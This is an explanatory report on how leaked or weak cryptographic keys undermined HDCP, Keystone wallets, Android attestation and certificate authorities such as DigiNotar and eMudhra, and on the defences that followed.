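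An attacker could extract the lists from 40 devices or from 40 programs that play protected video, but buying them was easier. The licence agreement offered manufacturers 10,000 pairs of lists for $16,000, which works out at $64 for 40 pairs. Crosby and colleagues described this as the authority selling a large part of its master secret to every licensee.

Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in the early 1980s and had already recognised that users could defeat it this way, by pooling their secrets. A larger matrix raises the number of devices needed to break the scheme, but every device must then store a longer private list. An HDCP list is 280 bytes, and it would have to be about 70,000 bytes to withstand a licensee with 10,000 lists.

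Intel's designers wanted HDCP to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip, so they invented their own method. Crosby and colleagues found an RSA design that needed 18,000 gates and estimated that a secure version of the whole system would fit in 30,000.

### Nine years of warning

Several people found the flaw independently in 2001. One was the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson, who said at a conference that summer that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. According to IT World Canada, Ferguson did not publish the details because he feared being prosecuted or sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law against getting around copy protection.

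*HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found no sign that the 2001 paper had changed Hollywood's plans for the next generation of televisions.

On Monday 13 September 2010, someone anonymously posted the master key on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, with instructions for using it (Softpedia's *Intel Not Very Concerned About HDCP Copy Protection Crack* describes the post). It is unclear how the poster got the key. An insider could have copied it from the authority, but anyone with the keys of about 40 devices could also have calculated it.

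Intel confirmed three days later that the key was real. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, said the company had used the posted numbers to derive device keys, and that these worked with the keys Intel's own technology produced. Keys derived from a made-up matrix would not have worked.

Intel was not very worried. iClarified quotes Waldrop as saying that anyone who wanted to use the key would have to build it into a chip. TechSpot reports that Intel also argued that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP, and that it could use the DMCA against anyone who sold a device that exploited the leak. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a similar prediction that the likely abusers were makers of black-market hardware, not people writing software at home.

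HDCP could no longer recognise a licensed device, and none of these arguments was about that point. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, written that week, said the system was now useless for security but agreed with Intel that little would change in the shops. It said the big manufacturers would probably keep paying for licences, because HDCP had always been more a way to control the electronics market than a security system. This seems to have been right. In 2012, Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* said that readers' televisions probably used the original version of HDCP, although a separate version 2 existed by then.

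Intel could rely on the law because its opponents were companies with products to sell. The threat of a lawsuit would do much less to deter a government or an anonymous thief.

### Why revocation no longer helped

HDCP had a revocation system. A player had to check whether the other device's public list was banned and, if so, refuse to send it video. Under the licence, the authority could ban a device if its private list had leaked or if the National Security Agency asked.

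Banning a public list works against someone who has copied the keys of one television, but someone with the matrix can generate a new public list each time the authority bans one. They could also copy the public list of a popular genuine television and calculate the matching private list. The authority would then have to choose between tolerating the copy and cutting off a customer who bought the genuine television.

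Crosby and colleagues described an even simpler trick. A pirate receiver could repeat whatever public list the player had just sent and calculate the matching private list on the spot. The protocol did not require a player to notice that the other device had the same public list as its own, and a ban on that list would be a ban on the player itself. (The trick works only if the authority uses the same matrix for players and screens, which Crosby and colleagues assumed for simplicity.)

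They also considered whether the authority could repair HDCP by issuing a certificate for each public list. Certificates would stop a forger from inventing new devices, but not from copying existing ones. The forger could record a genuine device's certificate, which is public, and use the matrix to calculate that device's private list. A public-key register would also fail, because the matrix reveals the private list of every registered device.

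The authority could have switched to a new matrix, but only for new products. If A's private list comes from the old matrix and B's from a new one, their sums will not match, so a new player would not work with any television people already owned. Intel cited the large number of existing devices as a reason for confidence, but that number also made the key practically impossible to replace.

### Keystone's check for counterfeit wallets

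A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the secret keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. A counterfeit could let a criminal steal that currency, so buyers have good reason to test a new wallet before trusting it. In the autumn of 2026, another manufacturer, Ledger, linked a reseller in Southeast Asia to thefts of $86 million.

The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) explains how Keystone's test works, drawing partly on the company's published firmware.

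1. Keystone's website displays a QR code that contains a short code in encrypted form.
2. The owner scans it with the wallet.
3. The wallet decrypts the short code with a key installed at the factory, and displays it.
4. The owner types the code into the website, which confirms that it is correct.

The website shows the QR code before the wallet has sent it anything. Unless the site has some other way to find out which wallet the owner has, every wallet must decrypt the code with the same key. This makes the test convenient, but anyone who copies that key can build a device that passes. The key is used only for this test, not to create the owner's own keys or approve payments.

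The company had earlier described a design that sounds safer. In *Web Authentication*, Kim wrote that each Keystone had its own key pair in a secure element, and that the website's side of the test ran in an HSM that held only the device's public key. An attacker would have had to break into both at the same time, which Kim thought "extremely improbable". If the 2026 wallets had worked this way, stealing the website's data would not have been enough to make a counterfeit pass the test. Either Keystone had since changed the design, or Kim's account did not match the actual design.

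Keystone's *Device Verification Guarantee*, the page where owners ran the test, promised that a wallet that passed was "genuine and has not been tampered with". That promise was too strong even before the theft, because a correct code shows only that the wallet has the key, and somebody might have altered a genuine wallet without destroying the key.

### The theft

On 20 October 2026, Keystone noticed unauthorised access to its website and blocked the access the same day. The intruder had exploited a flaw in another company's data-monitoring tool to gain more privileges. On 24 October, Keystone announced that a third party had obtained customers' shipping details. According to Harrison (2026), in *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*, a customer had by then already reported a phone call from a fraudster who knew about their order. Two days after its announcement,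 Keystone said the intruder had also taken the key for checking wallets.

Keystone has not said where it kept this key. With public-key encryption, the website would have needed only the public half to prepare its QR codes, and the secret half could have stayed offline at the factory. So either the website used the same secret as the wallets, or somebody left a copy of the wallets' secret where an intruder on the website could reach it, and Keystone could have avoided either mistake.

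The two thefts are also worse together than separately. The intruder took 25,964 purchase records with names, addresses and order details. Keystone has warned customers about impostors who offer replacement devices. With the stolen key, an impostor could send these customers a replacement that passes Keystone's own test. As of 27 October, the company had not reported any counterfeits or thefts.

### A key that nobody can replace

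The factory writes the key into memory that can be written only once, and the firmware rejects a second key. Keystone therefore can't replace the key in wallets it has already made. It stopped shipping, said that newly built wallets would have a new key, and decided to destroy the 18,835 unsold wallets with the old key.

Write-once memory is normally a sensible precaution because it stops an attacker from substituting another key. But because of it, Keystone lost its entire unsold stock. The company knew these wallets were genuine, since they had never left its control, and it could have given each one a new key if the memory had been rewritable.

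Rewritable memory would not have helped with wallets that customers already had. Keystone would have to check that a wallet was genuine before sending it a new key over the internet, and the theft had ruined its only test for this. A separate secret in each wallet, which the website had never held, would have solved this problem. Without one, owners would have to send their wallets back.

Selling the old stock at a discount with a warning would also have left the buyers of another 18,835 wallets unsure whether theirs were real. Once Keystone stops supplying wallets with the old key, any that turn up later are suspicious for that reason alone.

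### Trust by date of delivery

Keystone's advice to owners now depends on when their wallet arrived. If it arrived before 20 October and passes the test, the company says they can treat it as genuine. If it arrived later and has the old key, Keystone says that even after a pass "we cannot completely rule out the possibility that it is counterfeit". It advises these owners to contact the company and wait for confirmation before using the wallet.

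The reasoning behind the cutoff is that a counterfeiter needs the key to make a wallet that passes, so any wallet delivered before the theft must have got its key from Keystone's factory. But 20 October is the day Keystone discovered the intruder, and the company has not said when the intruder first got in. If that happened in August, for example, the thief would have had two months to make and deliver counterfeits, and anyone following Keystone's advice would now treat them as genuine.

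Making a counterfeit that looks and behaves like a Keystone probably takes weeks at least, so an intruder who got in a few days before 20 October could hardly have delivered any by then. A longer intrusion would make the cutoff unsafe. Keystone may have server logs that rule this out, but it hasn't published a date for the start of the intrusion. Until it does, owners whose wallets arrived in the weeks before 20 October have less reason for confidence than those who bought theirs in 2024.

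The date also doesn't help people who buy a wallet second-hand. Someone who buys one in November has only the seller's word, and perhaps a receipt, as evidence of when it left the factory.

### Records instead of the check

Swissbit, which makes small security keys for logging in to computer systems, had a similar problem in 2025. All Swissbit devices of the same model share a batch key, just as groups of Android phones with factory-installed attestation keys share one. Swissbit normally changes a model's batch key after making at least 100,000 units, but it had never changed the key for its iShield Key 1.

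In July 2025 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Swissbit that an attacker could recover the attestation key from an iShield Key 1 that lacked an October 2024 security update. Installing the update did not protect owners, because updated devices had the same attestation key as the others. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2025-01* (2025) concedes that a sophisticated attacker could make a fake that is "indistinguishable from a legitimate one", and tells organisations to stop trusting the attestation of newly registered iShield Key 1 devices.

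The word "newly" makes this another rule based on dates. An organisation that registered an employee's device before anyone could have recovered the shared key can keep using that device, because the device created its own login key when it registered and the organisation has a record of it. If a device arrives now, the organisation has to find another way to establish where it came from.

As with any clone, further challenges would not expose a counterfeit Swissbit device or Keystone wallet that has the shared key. The manufacturer might find differences by opening the device, but that is slow and may destroy it. The only other evidence is the paperwork showing who shipped the device, when, and who handled it.

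Keystone may be unable to supply that paperwork, because it had promised to protect customers' privacy by deleting their shipping details 180 days after each order. Its deletion tool often failed, which is partly why the intruder found records going back to 2024, but the company had erased about 25,000 others. After the breach, it shortened the period to 90 days. This makes sense for privacy, but an owner who needs to prove next year that a wallet arrived before 20 October 2026 should keep the receipt.

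## Android's factory-installed attestation keys

Many Android phones contain batch keys like those in Swissbit's devices, and many more services depend on the Android keys. When an app requests an attestation, the phone's secure hardware creates a key pair for the app and signs a certificate for the public half. The certificate states that the private half is in secure hardware. It also shows whether the bootloader is locked (so that the phone starts only approved software) and how recent the phone's security updates are. The app's server checks the certificate chain up to a Google root.

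Banking, payment and gaming apps use these checks to refuse phones whose owners have altered the operating system. Many rely on Play Integrity, a Google service that examines the phone for them. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) studied 6,281 apps that use it. Play Integrity began using hardware-backed evidence by default in May 2025 on phones with Android 13 or later, according to Android Authority's *Google Play’s latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025). The change made leaked attestation keys more valuable, because the easier ways to pass the checks stopped working.

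### One key for 100,000 phones

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key in each phone at the factory. Google supplied the keys. Phones in the same batch share a key to protect privacy, so that two companies can't recognise the same customer by comparing certificates. Each batch covers at least 100,000 phones, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026).

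The keys and their certificate chains came in files called keyboxes. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many manufacturers encrypted each phone's keybox so that only that phone's secure hardware could read it. A stolen copy would not work on another phone. But development tools often also accept unencrypted keys so that engineers can test unfinished phones. If a manufacturer or supplier puts an unencrypted keybox in phones it sells, someone can copy the key out.

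Google forbids this, but A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking attestations, says there is generally no practical way to test for it automatically. Google therefore relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

### When a keybox leaks

Until Google revokes a leaked batch key, anyone who has it can make another device pass as a locked, genuine phone, whatever software that device is running.

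Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) describes two common sources of leaks. Some manufacturers have released keys, knowingly or not, in firmware packages for their phones. People have also found flaws in phones' secure hardware that exposed the keys. The leaked keys then circulate in forums and on social networks.

How much harm this does is disputed. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys have surprisingly little effect on the security of most services. The keys are useful to people who have modified their own phones and want their apps to keep working, but a criminal planning mass fraud would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and would usually find phishing cheaper. A-SIT Plus also rejects presuming that every factory-installed key has leaked, since many phones protect theirs properly.

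Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) gives a more alarming account. It reported in August that criminals were using leaked keys to pass the online identity checks that banks run on new customers. Licel sells early warnings about leaked keys and didn't say how many cases there were, so this is weak evidence of how common the fraud is. But the report is plausible, and it doesn't really contradict A-SIT Plus, which agrees that leaked keys matter most when the attacker controls the device. Fraudsters who open accounts under stolen names have that control because they use their own phones.

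### Google's revocation list

Google originally put the address of a conventional revocation list in each attestation certificate, but found that system too inflexible. In 2019 it introduced a single list at a fixed web address. The list contains only keys with a problem. Each entry gives a certificate's serial number and marks it as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. It can also give a reason, such as a stolen key or a software flaw. Verifiers have to download the list and check it themselves.

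Revoking a leaked batch key also blocks the uncompromised phones that share it, so one leak can affect 100,000 phones or more. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, the owners might lose services such as Google Pay and would need the manufacturer to repair their phones.

Under the policy in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a leaked key always qualifies for revocation, and Google typically revokes it within several days of discovering the leak. However, Google considers how many phones are affected, and it usually waits if it can securely give them new keys. Verifiers continue to accept the leaked key until Google revokes it.

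Other estimates of the delay differ, partly because they measure different things. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that Google often revokes a key within days to a couple of weeks once many people are using it. Licel says that, on average, it sees malicious use of a key two months before revocation. Both could be true if Google takes weeks to discover a typical leak and then acts quickly. Keys used sparingly may last much longer. Some sellers promise keys that will work for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism about those offers.

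Google's documentation does not give a total number of revocations. Anyone can count the entries on the public list, but the count would not show how many phones are affected, because a single entry can cover an entire batch. Nor would it give a complete history, because the format lets Google remove entries for expired certificates.

### What a verifier can do without waiting

Services can detect some leaked keys before Google acts. Each batch key belongs to one manufacturer's phones, so Guardsquare suggests that services look for a key from one manufacturer on a phone that appears to come from another. A careful impostor could avoid this mismatch by imitating the right model, but would have to do so consistently.

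A service can also use pinning to recognise a phone it has dealt with before. The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, recommends this method. The app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware at first contact, and the service later accepts only answers that depend on that key. Someone with a leaked batch key can't produce those answers. An organisation that registered its Swissbit devices before the shared key was at risk is in a similar position. Pinning does not show that the phone was genuine at first contact, so a service that enrols new customers every day still needs the batch keys to be secret.

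### Remote key provisioning

Bires (2022), a Google engineer, announced a replacement called remote key provisioning. It gives each phone a permanent identity key, which only Google's server uses to recognise the phone, and a changing supply of attestation keys for apps.

1. The phone's chip creates a permanent key pair. In newer designs it derives the pair from a secret in its fuses, in the same way as DICE.
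2. The factory reads out the public half and uploads it to Google. The private half stays in the chip.
3. When the owner connects the phone to the internet, its secure hardware generates a set of attestation key pairs. It signs a request for certificates with the permanent key.
4. Google's server checks that the permanent key is one it knows and that the request is fresh. It then sends back certificates for the attestation keys.
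5. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app.
6. When the certificates expire or the supply runs low, the phone generates more keys and asks again.

The certificates now last 14 days, though in 2022 Google planned for them to last up to two months. If Google learns that a phone's software is compromised, it can stop issuing certificates to that phone until the owner installs a fix.

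Batch keys had protected privacy by making phones indistinguishable, so Google needed another way to protect it. The Android Open Source Project's design document, *Remote Provisioning HAL*, describes a server split into two parts. The phone's request contains an encrypted packet that identifies the phone, and a separate list of the new public keys. The first part of the server opens the packet, checks the phone's identity and finds a one-time secret, which it passes to the second part. The second part uses the secret to confirm that the list is unaltered, then issues the certificates. This keeps the attestation keys hidden from the first part and the phone's identity hidden from the second.

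Bires concluded that Google cannot link an attestation key to a particular phone. Google runs both parts, so this is true only as long as it keeps them separate. The design document relies on the server's design to prevent such abuse.

### What can still go wrong

Phone makers using this system no longer handle secret attestation keys, so their factories can't leak them. Google can also revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. The table compares a leaked batch key with the failures that remain possible.

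| Failure | What an attacker could do | What Google could do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody copies a factory batch key | Pose as any phone in the batch, for years if nobody notices | Revoke the key, which also affects every honest phone in the batch |
| Somebody copies a short-lived attestation key | Pose as one phone for up to 14 days | Revoke the certificate or let it expire |
| Somebody extracts a phone's permanent key | Keep requesting new certificates as that phone | Refuse further requests from that phone |
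| Somebody adds a false public key to a factory's upload | Obtain certificates for a phone that does not exist | Remove the key, if it can tell which one is false |
| Somebody takes control of Google's server | Certify any number of invented phones | Revoke the false certificates and issue new ones to real phones online |

The last two failures show that Google's server now has to trust that each uploaded key came from a real phone, much as a certificate authority has to trust that a key came from a real TPM. Google's list of permanent keys resembles a public-key register, except that manufacturers keep adding to it.

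A manufacturer can instead sign a certificate for each phone's permanent key and upload the keys later. Android's designers prefer the direct upload, because a manufacturer that signs certificates has to protect an issuing key with HSMs. They also plan for the processor's maker to record or certify the keys at its own site, so that the phone factory is not the only source. In a newer version, the server can check a signature from the secure element's maker and note this in the phone's attestation certificate.

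Independent auditors examine Google's server infrastructure under WebTrust, a set of audit standards for certificate authorities. The audits are useful evidence about that infrastructure, but they don't establish that every factory uploaded only genuine keys.

Remotely provisioned phones also depend much more on Google's server. A factory key works for years without contact with Google, but these phones would run out of valid certificates after about two weeks offline. If the server failed for that long, every phone that uses it would run out too. Google could also stop a working phone from producing valid attestations by refusing to renew its certificates.

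### A slow changeover and a new root

Bires expected remote provisioning to become mandatory with Android 13, but Google's documentation describes remote provisioning as still optional in Android 15. A-SIT Plus says Android 15 required it. Phones that launch with Android 16 can use only remote provisioning. Guardsquare reported in January 2026 that the switch was still under way.

In 2026 Google also replaced the root key for remotely provisioned phones. The old root key uses RSA and the new one uses elliptic curves. Google says the change improves security and reliability, and it plans to add a root key designed to resist quantum computers. The timetable was:

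- **January 2026:** Deadline for verifiers to add the new root certificate to their trusted lists.
- **1 February:** The new root key began signing certificate chains, and phones started receiving them that month.
- **10 April:** Remotely provisioned phones switched entirely to the new root.

Google advised verifiers not to fetch trusted roots automatically while checking phones, because anyone who tampered with the download could add a root of their own. Each service's operators therefore had to make the change manually. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* warns that any service that missed it now rejects most modern Android phones, whose keys are better protected. Such a service would still accept older phones and any leaked batch keys that Google had not revoked. Bayton does not name any service where this happened.

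Older phones with factory keys can't switch to the new root and will use the old one indefinitely. The old root's current certificate is valid until March 2042, almost seven years longer than the new root's, so the change doesn't block leaked keyboxes. But verifiers can easily distinguish the two systems, because only remotely provisioned phones have chains that end at the new root. A bank could require the new root for large payments, though this would inconvenience customers with older phones.

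Even a certificate chain to the new root does not show that the phone is under its owner's control or running unaltered software. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, got a compromised phone to sign forged images as genuine photographs, although the signing key never left its chip. Google acknowledges that such claims depend on the app and the operating system being intact and up to date. Guardsquare says that a compromised phone can answer challenges on behalf of other devices, even with remote provisioning. Services can look for signs of this, such as one remotely provisioned key that several phone models seem to be using.

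## Stolen certificate-issuing keys: DigiNotar in 2011 and eMudhra in 2026

Someone who took over Google's provisioning server could certify phones that do not exist. Nobody is known to have done this, and there appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a chip maker's key for issuing device certificates. This is only weak evidence that neither has happened, because a careful attacker would keep quiet and few outsiders look at chip certificates.

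The best-documented losses of control over certificate issuing involve websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate that links the bank's web address to a public key. Browsers trust the root keys of dozens of companies, and nearly all of them can certify any address. Anyone who can issue a false certificate for the bank and also controls the customer's connection can pose as the bank. Neither of the two cases below involved chips, and neither required anyone to steal the key itself.

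### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In June 2011 an intruder broke into its public web servers, which ran outdated software. By early July the intruder had reached the computers that issued certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that these computers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

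The issuing keys were in HSMs, and there is no evidence that any of them left the HSMs. The intruder did not need a copy, because some of the keys were already active and the HSMs signed the intruder's requests like any others. Between 10 and 20 July the intruder obtained certificates for Google, Skype, Facebook, Microsoft's update service and the CIA, among others.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it found but told neither the browser makers nor the public. It also missed one that covered all of Google's sites. In late August an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing a warning for Gmail. Chrome contained a list of the public keys that Google's sites could use, and the false certificate did not match it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

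Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all, because the intruder had deleted log entries and the servers held some serial numbers that DigiNotar could not match to any certificate. An issuer cannot put a certificate on a revocation list if it doesn't know the certificate exists. DigiNotar's online lookup service had been approving every certificate not known to be bad, so on 1 September the company changed it to reject every certificate missing from its records of genuine ones.

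The same service had recorded the internet addresses of browsers that checked whether the false Google certificate was still valid. In August these checks came from about 300,000 addresses, at least 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of people could be higher or lower, since a household can share one address and a phone can use several in a month. Whoever intercepted their connections could read their email and collect their passwords.

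Someone calling himself ComodoHacker claimed responsibility, saying he was a 21-year-old Iranian working alone. He had also claimed a smaller attack that March on Comodo, a certificate authority now called Sectigo. As proof, he signed a copy of the Windows calculator with the private key for the false Google certificate. The signature is good evidence that he was involved in the break-in, but he could not have redirected the traffic of hundreds of thousands of people alone. The interception probably needed help from Iranian internet providers or the state. No one is known to have been prosecuted.

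Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists. For Firefox, this meant releasing a new version for users to install. The Dutch government took over the company's operations in early September. It also asked Microsoft to wait a week before blocking DigiNotar in the Netherlands, because so many public services still used the company's certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the forum post.

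### Eight keys that anyone could calculate

eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority. On 17 October 2026 a researcher known only as Wayne was checking a public database of issuers' certificates when he found that eight of eMudhra's issuing keys were extremely weak, according to Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*. Six were for website certificates and two for certificates that vouch for software. Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key and sent the results to eMudhra, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

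These were elliptic-curve keys. To get the public key, a computer takes a fixed point on the curve and adds it to itself as many times as the secret number specifies. The toy exchange in the section on SIM cards similarly used powers of 5 and their remainders after division by 23, and the phone sent 4. An eavesdropper who suspects the secret is small can try 5<sup>1</sup>, 5<sup>2</sup>, 5<sup>3</sup> and 5<sup>4</sup>, get remainders 5, 2, 10 and 4, and stop at the match.

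This is hopeless against a proper key on eMudhra's curve, which is a random number more than 100 digits long. But all eight of these keys were below 256, and one of them was 4. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight from the public certificates in less than a second on a laptop.

The keys could be calculated from the public certificates, so nobody had to steal them, though early news reports treated the incident as a theft. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) said it was not known how the keys had left eMudhra. Helme points out that the certificates looked normal, since a public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes every format check. Sectigo had also signed certificates for all eight keys in May 2025, apparently without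 checking whether the keys were made from small numbers. Anyone could have calculated the keys for more than 17 months before Wayne reported them.

### Hours for browsers, longer for everything else

Wayne's report reached Google at 18:05 UTC, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla received it at 20:06, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla's public statement. Chrome and Firefox each regularly download a short list of blocked issuers, so neither needed an update or a restart to block the compromised certificates. Mozilla introduced its list in 2015.

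| Software | When it blocked the keys | What users or developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 17 October, 19:45 UTC | Nothing |
| Firefox | 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Nothing |
| Apple devices | 19 October | Nothing, except for some command-line tools |
| Microsoft | 20 October | Nothing |
| Programs written in Go | Fix released on 20 October | Rebuild and redistribute each program |
| Node.js | Fix still pending on 20 October | Wait, then update |

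eMudhra revoked its certificates for the eight keys on 18 October, but this alone would have left a gap. Each key had two certificates, one from eMudhra's own root and a cross-signed one from Sectigo's. A forger's signature would verify through either. Revoking eMudhra's certificate did nothing to Sectigo's, which Sectigo revoked a day later. Chrome's block instead matches the public key. It caught both certificates on the first evening and would also have caught a third that nobody knew about. Go's fix works in the same way, as The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) explains.

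Much other software never checks for revocation. Helme lists curl (a common download tool), Python, Java and most programs that run unattended. By default they trust any root certificate in a file on the disk. Many of them download and install software, so a forged certificate could let an attacker run code on the machine. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, notes that macOS had blocked the keys, but its built-in curl used a separate file that Apple had not yet updated. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, expects that some Linux systems and internet-connected devices could take years to update.

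Jackson's advice for software that cannot block a particular issuing key was to consider dropping the whole root. Mozilla did this on 20 October in the list of roots it maintains for other software. This also cut off websites whose certificates came from uncompromised keys under the same root. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates would need replacing, and Firefox users complained to Mozilla that they could not open two Indian government sites.

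### A test that produced the weak keys

eMudhra's preliminary explanation, quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, is that the keys came from a faulty script used on 30 April 2025. That day, staff held a key ceremony, a formal procedure for generating important keys in front of witnesses. The company planned to move some issuing keys to data centres in Europe and the United States, for customers who needed their data to stay there. It therefore added a rehearsal to the ceremony. The script generated each key in the HSM, encrypted it as if for transport, decrypted it and put it back.

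The first set of keys was sound. The set that came back had the same labels but contained different, much weaker numbers, and staff used it for the certificates by mistake. Comparing the public keys before and after the rehearsal would have exposed the problem immediately. eMudhra has not publicly explained how the script turned a long random number into one below 256. The HSM offered no protection, because an attacker who can calculate a key does not need to extract it.

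eMudhra said that it had put only one of the eight issuers into service and that none had issued a customer certificate, according to MK, in *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website-certificate business. This did not satisfy Google. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said that the company had not convincingly shown that the danger ended with the known weak keys, and withdrew trust from new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root.

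Google's caution seems justified. Krčmář reports in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů* that eMudhra revoked eight more issuing certificates in November because it could not document that it had handled their private keys safely. Microsoft also withdrew its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. The accounting firm KPMG is investigating for eMudhra, and the Indian government has opened its own inquiry. Mozilla's public file on the incident, *eMudhra*, was still open on 10 November.

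### What the public logs could rule out

In DigiNotar's case, nobody could list the false certificates. Google's engineers responded by proposing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now covers website certificates. An issuer sends each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add it to the log, typically within a day. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject website certificates without these timestamps. Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that a forger therefore has to log a false Google certificate before using it against a browser, and that Google watches the logs for such certificates.

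The operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection, because the log is a tree of digests. Suppose the log holds certificates A, B, C and D. The operator computes a digest of each, then one for the pair A and B, another for the pair C and D, and finally a top digest from those two.

- **Checking that C is in the log:** The operator supplies the digest of D and the digest of the pair A and B. The auditor combines these with C and should arrive at the published top digest. In a log of a billion certificates, this takes only about 30 digests.
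- **Checking that nobody has altered the past:** When E and F join the log, the operator has to show that the new top digest was built on the old one. If someone had replaced B, the digest of the first pair would be different and the old top digest could no longer appear in the tree.

Auditors also need to compare top digests with one another, or a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people. Logs' own signing keys can leak too. Feisty Duck, a security newsletter, reported the compromise of a key belonging to one of DigiCert's logs in May 2020. Someone with that key could sign timestamps for certificates that never entered the log. Chrome requires timestamps from logs run by at least two operators, which makes a single leaked key much less useful.

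Before Chrome's block, no log contained any website certificate issued under the six eMudhra website keys. The Chrome team could therefore say that Chrome would not have trusted a forged one by default, even though the keys had been exposed for more than 17 months. This assurance applies only to browsers that require logging. A forger targeting curl or Python had no reason to log a certificate. The logs are also little help with the two software-signing keys, since issuers do not normally log that kind of certificate. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, but these kinds of misuse would have left little evidence.

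After a leak, logs can also be used to find everything that depends on the leaked key and to date certificates. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) matched private keys exposed on GitHub and elsewhere to 139,767 certificates in the logs, and traced 4,614 of them to a single key. Chrome uses log timestamps to date certificates under eMudhra's remaining root, and still accepts those whose earliest timestamp is from 16 November 2026 or before. A forger can write any date into a certificate, but cannot get an old timestamp from a log. Keystone had no dating method this reliable, and had to tell its customers to judge a wallet by its delivery date.

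### Chip certificates have no public log

No chip maker appears to publish a log of the device certificates it issues. NVIDIA has a certificate lookup service, but it is not a log because outsiders cannot search it for GPUs that don't exist. The length of a full public log would reveal how many chips the company had made, and a public list of permanent identities could help people track phones and PCs. The log could contain digests instead of full certificates, but its length would still reveal the number of chips.

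A log would also need different auditors. Google can spot a false certificate for its own address because it knows which ones it ordered, but a GPU that doesn't exist has no owner to notice a false certificate. An auditor would have to compare the number of entries with an independent count of chips leaving the factory. Surplus entries would show that something was wrong, but not which entries were false.

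Offline verifiers could still use a log, because the signed timestamp can be sent with the certificate, but they would not learn of any leak since their last update. Inspectors checking chips under an agreement could load a fresh list of blocked keys before each visit, so they might be more like Chrome than curl. Equipment that checks chips automatically and rarely gets updates would be more like curl, and if its trusted root key is in fuses, nobody could remove that key.

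If an issuing key were stolen, the manufacturer could sign new certificates for its existing chips with a new issuing key, because the theft would not expose the identity keys inside them. But it would need a list of genuine public keys that the thief could not have altered. A public log would provide one, up to the date of the theft. DigiNotar had only its own records, on servers that the intruder had controlled for weeks.

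## Leaked firmware-signing keys: Intel Boot Guard and PKfail

An issuing key is used to certify devices, whereas a firmware-signing key determines what low-level software they will run. The manufacturer keeps the private half, and the device needs only the public half, or a digest of it, to check signatures. A thief can therefore steal the private half from the manufacturer's computers without touching a device.

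The thief can use this key to sign firmware that makes a genuine machine, with a valid certificate, report an approved operating system while running a different one. They can't use it to answer a challenge, because it isn't an identity key.

### When measured boot reveals the change

A signature check decides whether software may run, while measured boot, the layer-by-layer measurement behind attestation reports, records which software ran. On a PC, each program in the boot sequence sends a digest of the next one to the TPM, which records it in a register and later signs the register's value for a verifier.

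Software can't set this register to a value of its choice, because the TPM combines each new digest with the value already there. In a toy version, the TPM multiplies the register by 10, adds the digest and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the firmware's digest is 4 and the bootloader's is 7, the register goes from 0 to 4 to 47. Altered firmware with a digest of 5 would lead to 57 instead. Later software could easily find a number that brings the toy register back to 47, but nobody knows how to do this with the function real TPMs use.

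Someone with a stolen signing key can sign altered firmware, but its digest will differ from the original's. Measured boot will therefore reveal the change if the code that takes the first measurement is genuine and the verifier knows the digests of the manufacturer's real releases.

If the altered firmware takes the first measurement, it can send the TPM the digest of the version it replaced. Some GPUs, such as the H100, derive their attestation keys from firmware digests, so they also depend on genuine code to compute those digests.

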